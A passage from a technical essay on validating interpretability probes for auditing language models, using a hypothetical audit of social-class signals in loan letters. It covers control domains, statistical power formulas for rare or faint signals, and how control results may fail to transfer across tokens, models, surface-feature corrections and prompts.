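|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Hand-annotated text | The word itself | Poor, because each word has its own label |
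| Sentiment | Star ratings | Words of praise and complaint | Good in form, but nearly every text states it |
| Language identity | Any reader of the language | Almost every word | Good in form, but far too easy |
| Cycle of months | The calendar | Twelve month names | Poor, because the months form a circle |
| Places and dates | Maps and historical records | Names and numerals | Poor, unless recast as two classes |
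| Perceptual similarity | Human judgements | The words or codes in the prompt | Poor, because it compares distances |

Part of speech has the most reliable labels, but averaging over a letter would mix its nouns with its verbs, so this control suits an audit that probes single tokens. Even for single tokens, Pimentel and colleagues found that the word alone provides most of the information about its part of speech.

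Language identity is useful for catching basic faults. If a pipeline cannot separate letters written in French from letters written in English, something basic has gone wrong, such as labels shifted by a row. Passing this test rules out little else, because almost every token indicates the language.

Months, places and dates have undisputed answers. A probe for months has to predict two numbers, cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12) for month m, so that December comes out next to January. This changes the last steps of the pipeline. With only twelve names, the probe may also have memorised "March" from its training data, so a fair test would use months it has not seen. Places offer many more names, but in the experiment on Pythia-160M in *The Dead Salmons*, the model's word vectors alone predicted location better than guessing. An auditor could turn dates into a two-class task by asking whether a text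 describes events before or after 1900, if she removed the years from the text.

Perceptual similarity is a poor control for the loan letters, but research on it reveals a problem that affects every domain in the table. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, studied taste, pitch, colour and emotion in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model short prompts, such as a request to describe a colour with a given code, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. At each layer they measured the distance between every pair of colours as

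d = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states. They then ranked the pairs by distance and correlated this ranking with one derived from human data. If people find red closer to orange than to blue, the hidden states should show the same order.

All four domains showed some human-like structure, which generally peaked earliest for taste, followed by pitch, colour and emotion. The structure was weak in the early layers, clearest in the middle, and weaker again towards the end, though it weakened less for emotion. The pattern also varied by model. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the colour structure faded and then partly returned in the deeper layers. Taste's position in the order is the least certain, because its correlations were lower and its curves noisier than those of the other domains.

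An auditor who reads only one layer could therefore fail a control because she picked a domain whose structure is strongest in another layer. She could then mistake this limitation of her pipeline for a fault in the code. If she searches all layers in the control, she has to search them in the audit too. No probes were trained in the study, so its results don't establish which layer she should use. A linear probe may find a colour direction even in a layer where other differences between the prompts dominate the distances.

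### A control for the loan letters

Product reviews meet the first requirement reasonably well, since the star ratings come from the reviewers, but they do badly on the auditor's other requirements. Reviews are usually shorter and less formal than letters to a bank, and counting words like "excellent" and "broken" is enough to label many of them correctly. A pass would show that the software reads real hidden states and attaches the right labels to them, but not that the pipeline could find a property mentioned in about fifteen letters out of 300.

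A better control would use home insurance claim letters. These also deal with sums and dates and reveal things about the writer in passing. The auditor could probe for whether the writer has children at home, which she could check in the insurer's records. One letter might mention water damage in a nursery and another a burglary during the school run, while many would give no sign either way.

She would choose 150 letters from parents and 150 from non-parents, all similar in length to the loan letters, and remove letterheads and form fields. Parents may have larger homes and make larger claims, so she should pair each parent's letter with a non-parent's letter of similar length, about similar damage and for a similar sum. She should then check whether the pairs also match on something she did not use to pair them, such as the writer's age. In the melanoma study, pairs that looked balanced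 when one model scored them differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in other features when the second model scored them.

Before training a probe, she would test whether a small classifier can identify the parents from length, layout and the sum claimed. If it can, the pairs need more work. A classifier that succeeds by using words like "nursery" is less of a concern, because the loan letters also reveal class through words.

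She also needs evidence that the bank's model can recognise the property. After each letter, she could ask the model how likely it is that the writer has children, and compute an AUC from its answers. If the AUC was near 0.5, she would choose another property. If it was 0.80, she might record a pass mark of 0.70 for the probe before the run, well above the 0.59 that a useless probe might reach by chance. As with the reviews, the model's success would not guarantee that the layer she probes contains the answer.

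She would then run the pipeline exactly as she did on the loan letters. The hardest choice is how many of the insurance letters should contain a clue. If most of them mention a child, the control is much easier than the audit. If only fifteen do, even a sound pipeline may fail the control, because 300 letters may be too few for it to detect such a rare signal.

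## How weak a signal the pipeline can detect

Before the auditor decides how many of her insurance letters should mention a child, she needs to estimate her pipeline's power, which is the probability that it detects a signal of a given strength.

*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) applied power analysis to the related problem of how many test texts researchers need to tell two probes apart. It simulated many test sets, counted how often the difference was statistically significant, and took a power of 0.8 as the usual minimum. Hai and Li study how rare and how faint a signal can be before a probe's score looks like guessing, which is closer to the auditor's question.

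### The best score a probe can reach

How weak a signal the pipeline can detect depends on the signal's purity and separation. The purity *a* is the fraction of texts that carry any evidence of the property. The separation *s* is measured among those texts. It is the distance between the two classes' average hidden states, in units of the spread within each class (the Mahalanobis distance). At a separation of 1 the two classes overlap heavily, and at 8 they hardly overlap.

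Hai and Li assume that probe scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every group, and that texts without a clue lie halfway between the two classes, whatever their label. In units of that spread, positive texts with a clue then average s/2, negative texts with a clue average −s/2, and texts without a clue average 0.

The difference between the scores of a random positive text and a random negative text has a standard deviation of √2. The positive text therefore scores higher with probability Φ(gap/√2), where the gap is the difference between the two average scores and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The gap depends on how many of the two texts contain a clue.

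| Texts with a clue | Share of pairs | Average gap | Chance that the positive text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | a² | s | Φ(s/√2) |
| One | 2a(1 − a) | s/2 | Φ(s/(2√2)) |
| Neither | (1 − a)² | 0 | 1/2 |

Multiplying each chance by its share of pairs and adding up the results gives the best possible AUC:

AUC = a² Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2

Suppose that 30 percent of texts have a faint clue, with s = 1. In 9 percent of pairs of one positive and one negative text, both texts have a clue, and the positive text scores higher with probability 0.76. In 42 percent of pairs, only one text has a clue, and the probability is 0.64. In the other 49 percent, neither does, and the probability is 0.5. The best possible AUC is the weighted average of these probabilities, about 0.58.

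As the clues become clearer (as s grows), the formula approaches a limit of 1/2 + a(2 − a)/2, which is 0.755 when 30 percent of texts have a clue. A more flexible probe cannot exceed this limit, because under these assumptions no classifier can rank the texts better than a linear probe does.

When every text has a clue, the formula reduces to Φ(s/√2), which is 0.76 for s = 1, 0.92 for s = 2 and 0.998 for s = 4. An AUC of 1.0 on product reviews therefore means the separation is at least about 4, and it could be 40. Success at either separation is little evidence that the pipeline would detect a separation of 1.

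### From the best score to the power

Whether a probe can detect an AUC of 0.58 depends on how far useless probes stray from 0.5. For n test texts, half in each class, the standard deviation σ₀ of chance scores is about 1/√(3n). A one-sided test with a 5 percent false-positive rate reports a finding when the AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than 1.645σ₀. If the AUC also varies by about σ₀ when there is a signal, then

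power ≈ Φ((AUC − 0.5)/σ₀ − 1.645)

With 100 test texts, σ₀ is 0.058, so the best AUC in the example is 1.40 standard deviations above 0.5. This is below the test's threshold, and the power is only about 0.40. With 400 texts, σ₀ is 0.029 and the power is about 0.88.

A sentiment control with s = 8 and a clue in every text would have an AUC of about 1.0 at either size, so we could not use it to tell an audit that will probably miss the signal from one that will probably find it.

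Hai and Li turn the calculation round to find the lowest purity a* that an audit can detect:

a* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂)/(s√n)

Here z₁ sets the false-positive rate and z₂ sets the power. A 5 percent false-positive rate corresponds to z₁ = 1.645, 80 percent power to z₂ = 0.84, and 50 percent power to z₂ = 0. Because n appears under a square root, an auditor needs four times as many texts to detect a signal that is half as common.

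The formula comes from replacing Φ with a straight line near zero, Φ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/√(2π). The terms in a² then cancel, and the best AUC exceeds 0.5 by a·s/(2√π). Setting this excess equal to (z₁ + z₂)/√(3n) and solving for a gives the constant 2√π/√3, or about 2.05.

This shortcut works well for small separations and badly for large ones. At s = 1 and a = 0.3, it gives an excess over 0.5 of 0.085, close to the true figure of 0.081. At s = 8 with 300 texts, it gives seven as the number of texts with a clue needed for a power of 50 percent, while the full law gives seventeen. Hai and Li note that the boundary no longer depends on s beyond a separation of about 6, and every separation they measured in their main experiment was above 8. An auditor should therefore use the full law, which takes no more effort on a computer.

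An audit may also fall short of 80 percent power at every purity. If s is only 0.2, the best AUC is 0.556 even when every text has a clue, and an audit with 300 test texts needs an AUC of 0.583 to reach that power.

### Fifteen letters out of 300

The auditor's purity is 15/300, or 0.05. Even if those fifteen clues were unmistakable (s = 8), the best AUC she could expect would be 0.549. The standard deviation of chance scores is 0.047, including the factor of 1.4 for pooled cross-validation. She would need an AUC above 0.577 to report a finding, and she would have about a 27 percent chance of getting one that high.

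If the clues were faint (s = 1), the best AUC would be 0.514 and the power about 9 percent, hardly more than the 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Her actual score of 0.52 is within one standard deviation of both 0.5 and 0.549.

To reach a power of 80 percent, she would need about 1,700 letters if unmistakable clues appeared at the same rate, or about 21,000 if the clues were faint. She would need far fewer if she raised the purity, since her 300 letters would be enough if 37 of them had unmistakable clues. She could look for more letters that mention a school or a parent's job, because she is studying the model, not how often applicants reveal their class.

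Hai and Li point out that the factor of 1.4 is unnecessary for a single held-out test set. Using one would not fix her audit, because holding out a fifth of the letters would leave only 60 to test on, and the standard deviation of chance scores would be 0.075.

### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested their law on four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probing each model for gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they used 680 sentences that mention it and 680 neutral sentences. The sentences that mention the attribute come in pairs that differ only in a word or phrase, such as "man" or "woman". The neutral sentences have the same contexts but refer to a "person" or an "individual". They lowered the purity by mixing in neutral sentences with random labels.

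When every sentence mentioned the attribute, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000, although their estimated separations ranged from 8.3 to 39.8. With 300 sentences and a purity of 0.3, the AUC fell to between 0.671 and 0.729, below the law's maximum of 0.755. Across nine levels of purity, the average gap between the law and the measured AUC was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst, gender in BERT.

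The close fit is weaker evidence for the law than it looks. The predicted curve is almost the same for all separations above 6.6, so these data could hardly have contradicted the law's account of separation. Hai and Li also built the dilution into the data by giving the neutral sentences random labels. The experiment does show that trained probes on real hidden states come fairly close to the maximum when the clues are clear. The evidence for faint clues comes mostly from artificial data, where the law matched the best possible probe to within 0.006 in 35 combinations of separation and purity.

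Another experiment on real models comes closer to testing faint clues. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentence pairs and kept 208 pairs that still contained the right words. The separations fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8, and the AUC was 0.984, close to the 0.977 that the law predicts. Template sentences evidently make a property look easier to detect than it is in more natural text, and an auditor who builds a control from templates should expect the same effect.

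The law also describes the best possible probe, but an auditor has to train hers on limited data. To detect half the signals in artificial data, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the purity that the theory required. In each round of cross-validation, the probe for the loan letters would have about twelve letters with clues to learn from, some about schools and others about jobs. The figure of 27 percent is therefore probably too high.

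A more flexible probe is unlikely to help. With 300 sentences and purities of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the linear probe detected the attribute in 69 of 72 cases, compared with 53 for a small neural network and 46 for a kernel classifier. The flexible probes had more to learn from the same few sentences.

Hai and Li identify one situation in which a linear probe loses information for geometric reasons. If hidden states lie on a curved surface, a linear probe measures the straight-line distance between classes. On a sphere, that distance cannot exceed the diameter, even when the path along the surface is longer. A nonlinear probe could in principle follow the surface, but on artificial spheres with noise in all directions, even a classifier given the true sphere did no better than the linear probe. Hai and Li did not measure how much curvature weakens a probe on a language model, so this limit remains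 mostly theoretical.

The law used in the calculation for the loan letters assumes that texts without a clue carry no information, which could make the calculation too pessimistic. Hai and Li's neutral sentences did carry some information. A gender probe trained only on sentences with words like "man" and "woman" could tell neutral sentences about male-dominated occupations from those about female-dominated ones, with AUCs from 0.688 to 0.873. When they relabelled the neutral sentences so that the labels tended to follow the stereotypes, the AUC at low purity levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5.

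The other 285 loan letters may also contain clues to class, in their vocabulary or sentence structure, that a reader doesn't notice. If so, the purity is higher than 0.05, but these clues are probably very faint. The auditor can't determine how much they add from her count of letters or from the law.

### Weakening a control until it fails

The auditor can measure her pipeline's power with a graded control. She starts with a version the pipeline detects easily and weakens it step by step until the pipeline no longer detects it.

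For the insurance letters, she would sort a large pool by whether they give any sign of children at home. At each level of purity she would draw many samples of 300 letters, half from parents, run the whole pipeline on each sample, and record how often it reports a finding. The table gives the rates the law predicts for an ideal probe, including the factor of 1.4 for cross-validation.

| Letters with a clue, of 300 | Clear clues (s = 8): best AUC | Clear clues: power | Faint clues (s = 1): best AUC | Faint clues: power |
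|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00 | above 0.99 | 0.76 | above 0.99 |
| 150 | 0.87 | above 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 0.75 | above 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

A control with a clue in every letter passes in both cases. The difference appears only when the auditor puts the clue in fewer letters, and when only fifteen of the 300 letters contain it, she should expect a sound pipeline to fail most of the time. She should therefore run the insurance control with the clue in several different proportions of the letters, including fifteen in 300, and require a pass only at a proportion where a sound pipeline would rarely fail.

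The samples must not contain the same letter twice, because a repeated letter can appear in both the training and test sets. In one of Hai and Li's checks on pure noise, a sample of 1,000 was drawn from a pool of 680, so some items were repeated, and the false-positive rate rose to 12 percent even with the factor of 1.4.

Another way to weaken a control is to add noise to the hidden states, which reduces the separation. If the noise has the same shape as the natural spread within each class and τ times its size, the separation falls from s to s/√(1 + τ²). Reducing s from 8 to 1 therefore requires noise nearly eight times as large as the natural spread. Noise is easy to add and needs no new letters, but it is added after the model has processed the text, so it can't test whether the model would represent a faint clue.

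The auditor can also use fewer letters to find out how large a sample the pipeline needs, though a smaller sample makes the probe worse and the test less precise. For a direct comparison with the loan letters, she has to keep the sample at 300.

These methods are not interchangeable, even when they lead to the same AUC. Fifteen letters with clear clues are about as useful to an ideal probe as 53 with faint ones, but a trained probe might find the direction more easily from one kind than the other, depending on how varied the clues are. Dilution is the closest match for the loan letters because they contain few clues, and adding noise is useful if she suspects the clues are also faint.

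A graded control can also show when a score fails to fall as the signal weakens. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) varied signal strength and noise together to test scores that measure how similar two sets of hidden states are. The raw scores stayed high for most combinations, even where noise overwhelmed the signal. Correcting for chance brought the scores there down to zero, which revealed the limit of detection.

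Power falls further when an audit must pass several tests before it reports a finding. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026), an audit of whether a model's internals reveal uncertainty that its outputs do not, required three results at once. It measured the power of the individual tests on artificial data but only bounded the power of the combination. If three tests each have a power of 0.8, the chance that all three succeed ranges from 0.4, when no two fail on the same sample, to 0.8, when they all succeed on the same samples. An auditor who requires her class probe to beat chance, a text classifier and a random network should run the graded control on all three requirements together.

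### The scale of an implanted signal

The strength at which a graded control fails is useful only if the auditor can compare it with the signal she is looking for. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, faced this problem in a study of how well language models' hidden states predict brain activity. To calibrate the pipeline, Jia generated artificial brain responses

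y = βx + ε

where x is an implanted feature with a variance of 1, β is its strength and ε is noise. With 100 random draws at each strength, the pipeline reached a detection rate of 80 percent at β = 1.49.

Jia warns that this threshold applies only to the simulation and is not an effect size for real brains, because the strength of the signal at a given β depends on the amount of noise. A β of 1.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.83 between the feature and the response if the noise has a variance of 1, but only 0.15 if the variance is 100. The experiment shows that the code can recover a known signal, but not that it would have found one as weak as those in the recordings. In a separate check with one strong implant, the predictive score was 0.987, while the average correlation in the real data was below 0.006 in all three datasets.

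Separation has this problem but purity does not, because the auditor can count the letters with clues in both domains. To measure s for social class, she would need enough letters with clues to show that the model separates the classes, which would already answer her question. She therefore has to choose the smallest separation she considers important. For example, she could decide that she cares about any signal for which a probe would reach an AUC of at least 0.76 on letters that all contain clues, which means setting s = 1.

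Even in the control domain, the separation is easy to overestimate. With 300 texts and 768 entries in each hidden state, the obvious estimate was 3.24 on data where Hai and Li had set the true value to 0, because random differences between the class averages add up over hundreds of entries. They reduced the estimate to 0.50 by computing the difference separately on two halves of the data and combining the results, which kept the noise in each half from reinforcing itself.

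*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) shows how to put an implanted signal on the same scale as the real one. It tested whether certain descriptors of a network in training predict anything about its response beyond what conventional measurements predict, and found no reliable sign that they do. The researchers then added a known signal to the real descriptors at increasing strengths, and detection became reliable once the signal was as large as the descriptors' unexplained variation.

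The study measured the implanted signal in the same way as the real one. The detection threshold was 0.710, and the descriptors scored 0.092. The test would therefore have detected a signal nearly eight times as large as the one observed, but the study draws no conclusions about anything weaker. The comparison also holds only for linear signals like the implanted one.

Without such a threshold, a low number can look more informative than it is. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* recommends computing statistical power before running an experiment, but one of its own results needs the same caution. At the token before OLMo's reply, the directions for refusing a request and for judging it morally had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. The paper interprets this as a sign of active separation. But hidden states at this token vary along so few dimensions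 that the similarity between two random directions would have to exceed 0.41 to count as unusual. A real overlap of 0.3 would therefore not have stood out from chance, and about a third of random pairs would probably have had a similarity at least as close to zero as the one observed.

Artificial data can also make a pipeline look more sensitive than it is on real text. In simulations, the method in *Excess Separability* reached a power of 0.8 when a probe's accuracy rose by one or two points between the first layer and the best one. On real models, its correction for surface differences varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance scores did. If the two sources of variation are independent, the smallest detectable effect grows by roughly 65 to 85 percent. The simulations did not show this increase because the correction used the exact surface feature that made the artificial texts differ,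 whereas on real text that feature only approximated the surface differences.

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, the study whose 30 trials per person were too few, similarly recommends computing power from the variation in the actual measurements rather than from an assumed effect size, because the required sample size can differ tenfold between the two methods.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), which measured how fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, applied this kind of check to its own results. One experiment used text from the task the model had been trained on. The smallest change it could detect was about three times the size of the effect on general text, and its positive control did not stand out either. The researchers labelled the experiment uninformative and did not claim that the effect was absent on the task.

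## Whether a pass in one domain carries over to another

Suppose the auditor gets round the problem of rare clues. She collects a new set of 300 loan letters, 90 of which mention something like a school or a parent's job, and chooses her insurance letters so that 90 of those 300 give a sign of children. The pipeline identifies the parents with an AUC of 0.72, above her pass mark of 0.70. On the new loan letters, the class probe again has an AUC of 0.52. She would like to conclude that the model does not represent class, at least where she looked. Her reasoning goes like this:

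1. The pipeline found a property in the insurance letters that the model was known to represent.
2. Whether the pipeline finds a property depends only on conditions that the two sets of letters share.
3. The pipeline would therefore have found a comparable representation of class in the loan letters.

"Comparable" means that the clues are about as common and as clear in both domains. The premise about shared conditions is the transport assumption. The control cannot support this premise, because it only shows what happened with the insurance letters. The two domains differ in some ways, and the auditor needs none of those differences to affect her pipeline.

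### Token position

A method can work at one token and fail at another, even in the same model, as with the moral directions in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a companion paper by the same author (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), describes how these directions were made. For each of three datasets of moral stories, fables and ethical judgements, the direction is the average hidden state for moral texts minus the average for neutral ones. The positive control measures how much each direction overlaps with the space formed by the others, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

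At OLMo-3's decision token, the last one before the model's reply, these known directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score at that token therefore could not show that a direction lacked moral content.

The cause is that the hidden states at this token vary along few dimensions. The participation ratio measures how many. If λᵢ is the variance of the hidden states along their i-th principal axis, then

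PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

With three axes and variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis, and N if N axes share it equally. In between, it is roughly the number of dimensions needed to explain 80 percent of the variance, according to the neuroscience paper *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*.

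The ratio at OLMo-3's decision token was 14.7. In a space of D equally varied dimensions, a random direction typically scores about √(k/D) on a subspace of k dimensions. With k = 3 and D = 14.7, that is 0.45. With D = 4,000, it would be 0.03, and a score of 0.45 would be unusually high. So the moral directions scored about the same as typical random ones. The paper describes them as scoring lower than random directions, but 0.557 is the upper end of the random scores, not the middle.

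Reblitz-Richardson reports that moral content was readable at the tokens of the request itself, where OLMo-3's participation ratio was between 40 and 63. An auditor who ran a control on those tokens but ran the audit at the decision token would be relying on a pass that the same control could not repeat at the decision token.

A low ratio alone does not settle the question. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had a ratio of only 12.8 at its decision token, but the moral directions still scored 0.53 there, above the random threshold of 0.48. So the auditor has to run the control at the token she cares about.

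This evidence also concerns a geometric score rather than a trained probe. The participation ratio describes where most of the variance lies, but a property can lie along an axis with very little variance. The direction that governs refusals in OLMo-3 is among the 10 percent of dimensions with the least variance, yet removing it cut the refusal rate from 25 percent to zero. A trained probe might well find such a direction in a narrow space. For probes, the evidence supports only the more general point that hidden states at different tokens of one text can have very different shapes.

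*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives more direct evidence that position matters. At the last token of a user's instruction, hidden states clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the last token of the fixed text that the chat format adds after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused. Removing this added text lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96 to 59 percent. An auditor's probe that read only the final token could pass a control on refusal and still give a misleading result for harmfulness. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which follows concepts through a model's layers at one fixed token, cites this finding and acknowledges that its own results may not hold for concepts encoded at other tokens.

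Pooling over many tokens does not remove the problem. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on 17 concepts in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For six concepts, including academic tone and bureaucratic language, every method had an AUC above 0.90. For six harder concepts, including toxicity and politeness, the best method scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the common practice of taking the last token.

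Academic tone would therefore pass as a control even if the auditor's pooling method lost a noticeable part of the signal for a harder property, so a pass is no evidence that the auditor chose a good method. The six easy concepts may also seem easier to detect than they are, because the passages with and without each concept came from different sources and the probe may have been detecting the source.

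### Model

An auditor who runs her own control on the audited model doesn't have to assume that anything carries over between models. The same geometric score shows why she should run one even if someone has already published a control for another model.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* recomputed the score that only 5% of random directions exceed, using tokens other than the decision token, and measured how unevenly the variance was spread.

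| Model | Share of variance in the largest entry | Participation ratio | Random threshold | Participation ratio after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 1.4% | 43 | 0.26 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 | 32% | 1.5 | 0.36 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59% | 1.0 | 0.92 | 39 |

A score of 0.5 would be well above chance in OLMo-3 but ordinary in Qwen2.5, where a direction would have to lie almost entirely inside the moral subspace to stand out.

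In Qwen2.5, one of the thousands of entries in each hidden state accounts for 59 percent of the variance. The participation ratio is even lower than this implies, presumably because several large entries rise and fall together along a single axis. Random directions drawn to match the hidden states nearly all point along this axis, so they all get high scores if the moral subspace also contains much of it. Llama's variance is almost as concentrated, but its threshold is much lower, so its moral subspace probably contains less of the dominant axis.

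The paper's remedy is to standardise the entries, rescaling each to the same mean and spread. It calculates the original means and spreads from texts with the same format and token position, leaving out the few tokens that tend to have extreme values. It then recomputes both the moral directions and the random ones. The paper checked the remedy on OLMo-3, which has no dominant entries, and the verdict stayed the same, as it should.

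The paper acknowledges that standardising can also flatten real differences in variance. Deleting every entry with more than 5 percent of the variance instead led to the opposite verdict on whether refusal is related to moral content. After standardising, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and its controls 0.10. After deletion, it scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. When the two corrections disagree like this, the paper recommends changing the token position or the prompt format, because neither correction can be trusted. Standardising also did not help at OLMo-3's decision token, where the largest entry had only 0.2 percent of the variance and the random threshold was still 0.52 afterwards.

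The auditor of the loan letters already rescales every entry, so a few large values should not dominate her probe. She could not have assumed this if she had relied on a published control that did not rescale.

Layers don't correspond neatly between models either. Another experiment in the paper swapped harmful content into and out of paired requests and measured whether adding it affected refusal more than removing it. Llama and OLMo-3 differed by 1.03 on this measure of asymmetry at layer 16, but by only 0.26 at layer 12. Llama's answer was apparently fixed before layer 16, so the comparison there was between models at different stages of processing, and the larger gap isn't good evidence of a basic difference between them.

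Even two versions of one model can differ in what they represent. Reblitz-Richardson tested a linear probe for moral content at 25 stages of OLMo-3's training, and it was 100 percent accurate at every stage. But the direction that governs refusal in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. Finding moral content in the base model would therefore be weak evidence that a pipeline could find refusal in the chat model.

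All of these geometric results come from one author's research programme, and no outside group has replicated them. The paper covers four models but establishes each kind of failure in only one or two. It also reports only the failures that the author caught, so it can't show how common they are. The auditor can use it as a list of things to check, but not to estimate how often a pass in one model fails to carry over to another.

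### Corrections for surface features

Many pipelines try to remove the influence of surface features, such as length, before training the probe. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove a short lemma about fitting this correction in one domain and using it in another.

They trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to mathematical problems were correct, using activations from a run in which the model judged its own answer. A probe could succeed by noticing what a correct solution usually looks like, so they recorded seven surface features, among them the numbers of words, digits and arithmetic symbols. They used linear regression to predict the activations F from the surface features X, then subtracted the prediction. If B_S is the fitted map in the source domain, its use in a target domain leaves

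R_T = F_T − X_T B_S

Adding and subtracting X_T B_T, where B_T is the map that the target domain would have given, turns this into

R_T = (F_T − X_T B_T) + X_T (B_T − B_S)

The expression in the first brackets is what would remain after a correction fitted in the target domain. The rest is an error equal to the surface features multiplied by the difference between the two maps.

Suppose one entry of the hidden state rises by 2 for every hundred words in an insurance letter, but by 5 in a loan letter. A correction fitted on the insurance letters removes only 2 of that 5, so the entry still rises by 3 for every hundred words in the loan letters. This remaining dependence on length can produce a false finding if length is related to class, and otherwise adds noise that can hide a real signal.

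Gulati and Wunder also applied their probes from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, to MATH, which is harder. The table gives the AUC on MATH.

| Model | Trained on MATH, uncorrected | Trained on GSM8K, uncorrected | Trained on GSM8K, corrected | Trained on GSM8K, surface features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.567 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.624 | 0.772 |
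| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.771 |

The correction did little harm within one domain. When Gulati and Wunder trained and tested on MATH, it lowered the AUC by at most 0.015. After the move from GSM8K, it lowered the AUC by 0.139 to 0.241, and Llama's probe ranked wrong answers above correct ones slightly more than half the time.

The results fit the lemma but do not prove that the extra error caused the drop, because the model's numerical precision and the maximum answer length also differed between the two datasets. The lemma cannot predict whether the error will reduce performance, or by how much, because the error might cancel some other difference between the domains. In the opposite direction, from MATH to GSM8K, the correction reduced performance by only 0.006 to 0.045.

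A cross-domain control trains a new probe for each domain, so it avoids part of this problem. But the auditor could easily carry over a fitted correction by accident, for example by computing it once and saving it in the pipeline. The means and spreads she uses for rescaling are fitted numbers too. She should use the same procedure in both domains but recompute all of these numbers for each.

Refitting removes the error in the lemma, but the correction may still do more harm in one domain than in the other. The auditor chose parents and non-parents whose insurance letters were of similar length, so correcting for length removes almost nothing that distinguishes them. If working-class applicants tend to write shorter loan letters, the same correction also removes the part of the class signal that varies with length, and the control could pass despite this loss in the audit.

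### Prompts

Some pipelines add a prompt to get the model to express a property. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tests how much prompt wording matters for probes of evaluation awareness, which are meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually average the hidden states over prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average over prompts that look like ordinary use. They then score the resulting direction by how well it separates other prompts of the two kinds.

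Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six ordinary framings and paired them in all 36 ways, using the same task text each time. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With one evaluation framing held fixed, changing only the ordinary framing could move the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both of their results lie within this range.

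A correlation over four models is fragile, and Noël acknowledges that chance could easily produce both signs. But the trend for each pair of framings was largely the same on separate halves of the scoring prompts (reliability 0.874), so it wasn't just noise from the choice of prompts. Noël's comparison of the directions themselves, in ten models from four families, is stronger evidence. Two directions built with the same pair of framings from different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different pairs, the similarity was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

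Only 0.8 percent of the variance in the score came from differences between the models. Far more came from how each model responded to each pair of framings, so testing on more items would hardly have made the comparison more reliable. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine pairs of framings, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the much smaller differences measured between the Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would be enough. When Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families, the sign of the trend again depended on the framing, but the figures varied a good deal.

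An auditor who copied the study of user status would end each text with an unfinished sentence about the property being probed. She would need one sentence for class and another for sentiment, so a pass with the sentiment wording would not show that the class wording worked. The loan-letter pipeline does not have this problem because it adds no prompt.

She would still be in a better position than the researchers in Noël's experiment, where the two framings define the direction, so changing the framing changes what they measure. A sentence that follows every letter is the same for both classes, so it cannot reveal the label. It can only affect how well the model brings the property to the token she reads. She could check this by trying several wordings in both the control and the audit and reporting all the scores. The figure of nine pairs applies to comparisons between models, so she can't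 use it to decide how many wordings she needs.

### Form of encoding

The last condition is the hardest to check. A linear probe that finds sentiment shows that the model encodes sentiment in a form that a linear probe can read, but the model might not encode class that way.

Suppose that two entries of the hidden state are each either +1 or −1, and that they have the same sign in working-class letters and opposite signs in middle-class ones. If each entry averages zero in both classes, no linear probe can beat an AUC of 0.5, however many letters it learns from, though a small neural network could separate the classes perfectly. A sentiment control on the same hidden states could pass with an AUC of 1.0 without revealing that a linear probe can't separate the classes.

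Researchers don't know how common such cases are. Agarwal compared linear probes with small neural networks on the 17 concepts in the pooling study. On two of the three models, the paper lists six concepts as nonlinear because the network's AUC was at least 0.03 higher. One of them is the sentiment of film reviews, and sentiment is a very common control. But the count of six is doubtful because the paper also says the network did worse than the linear probe on two of them, legal formality and the density of negations.

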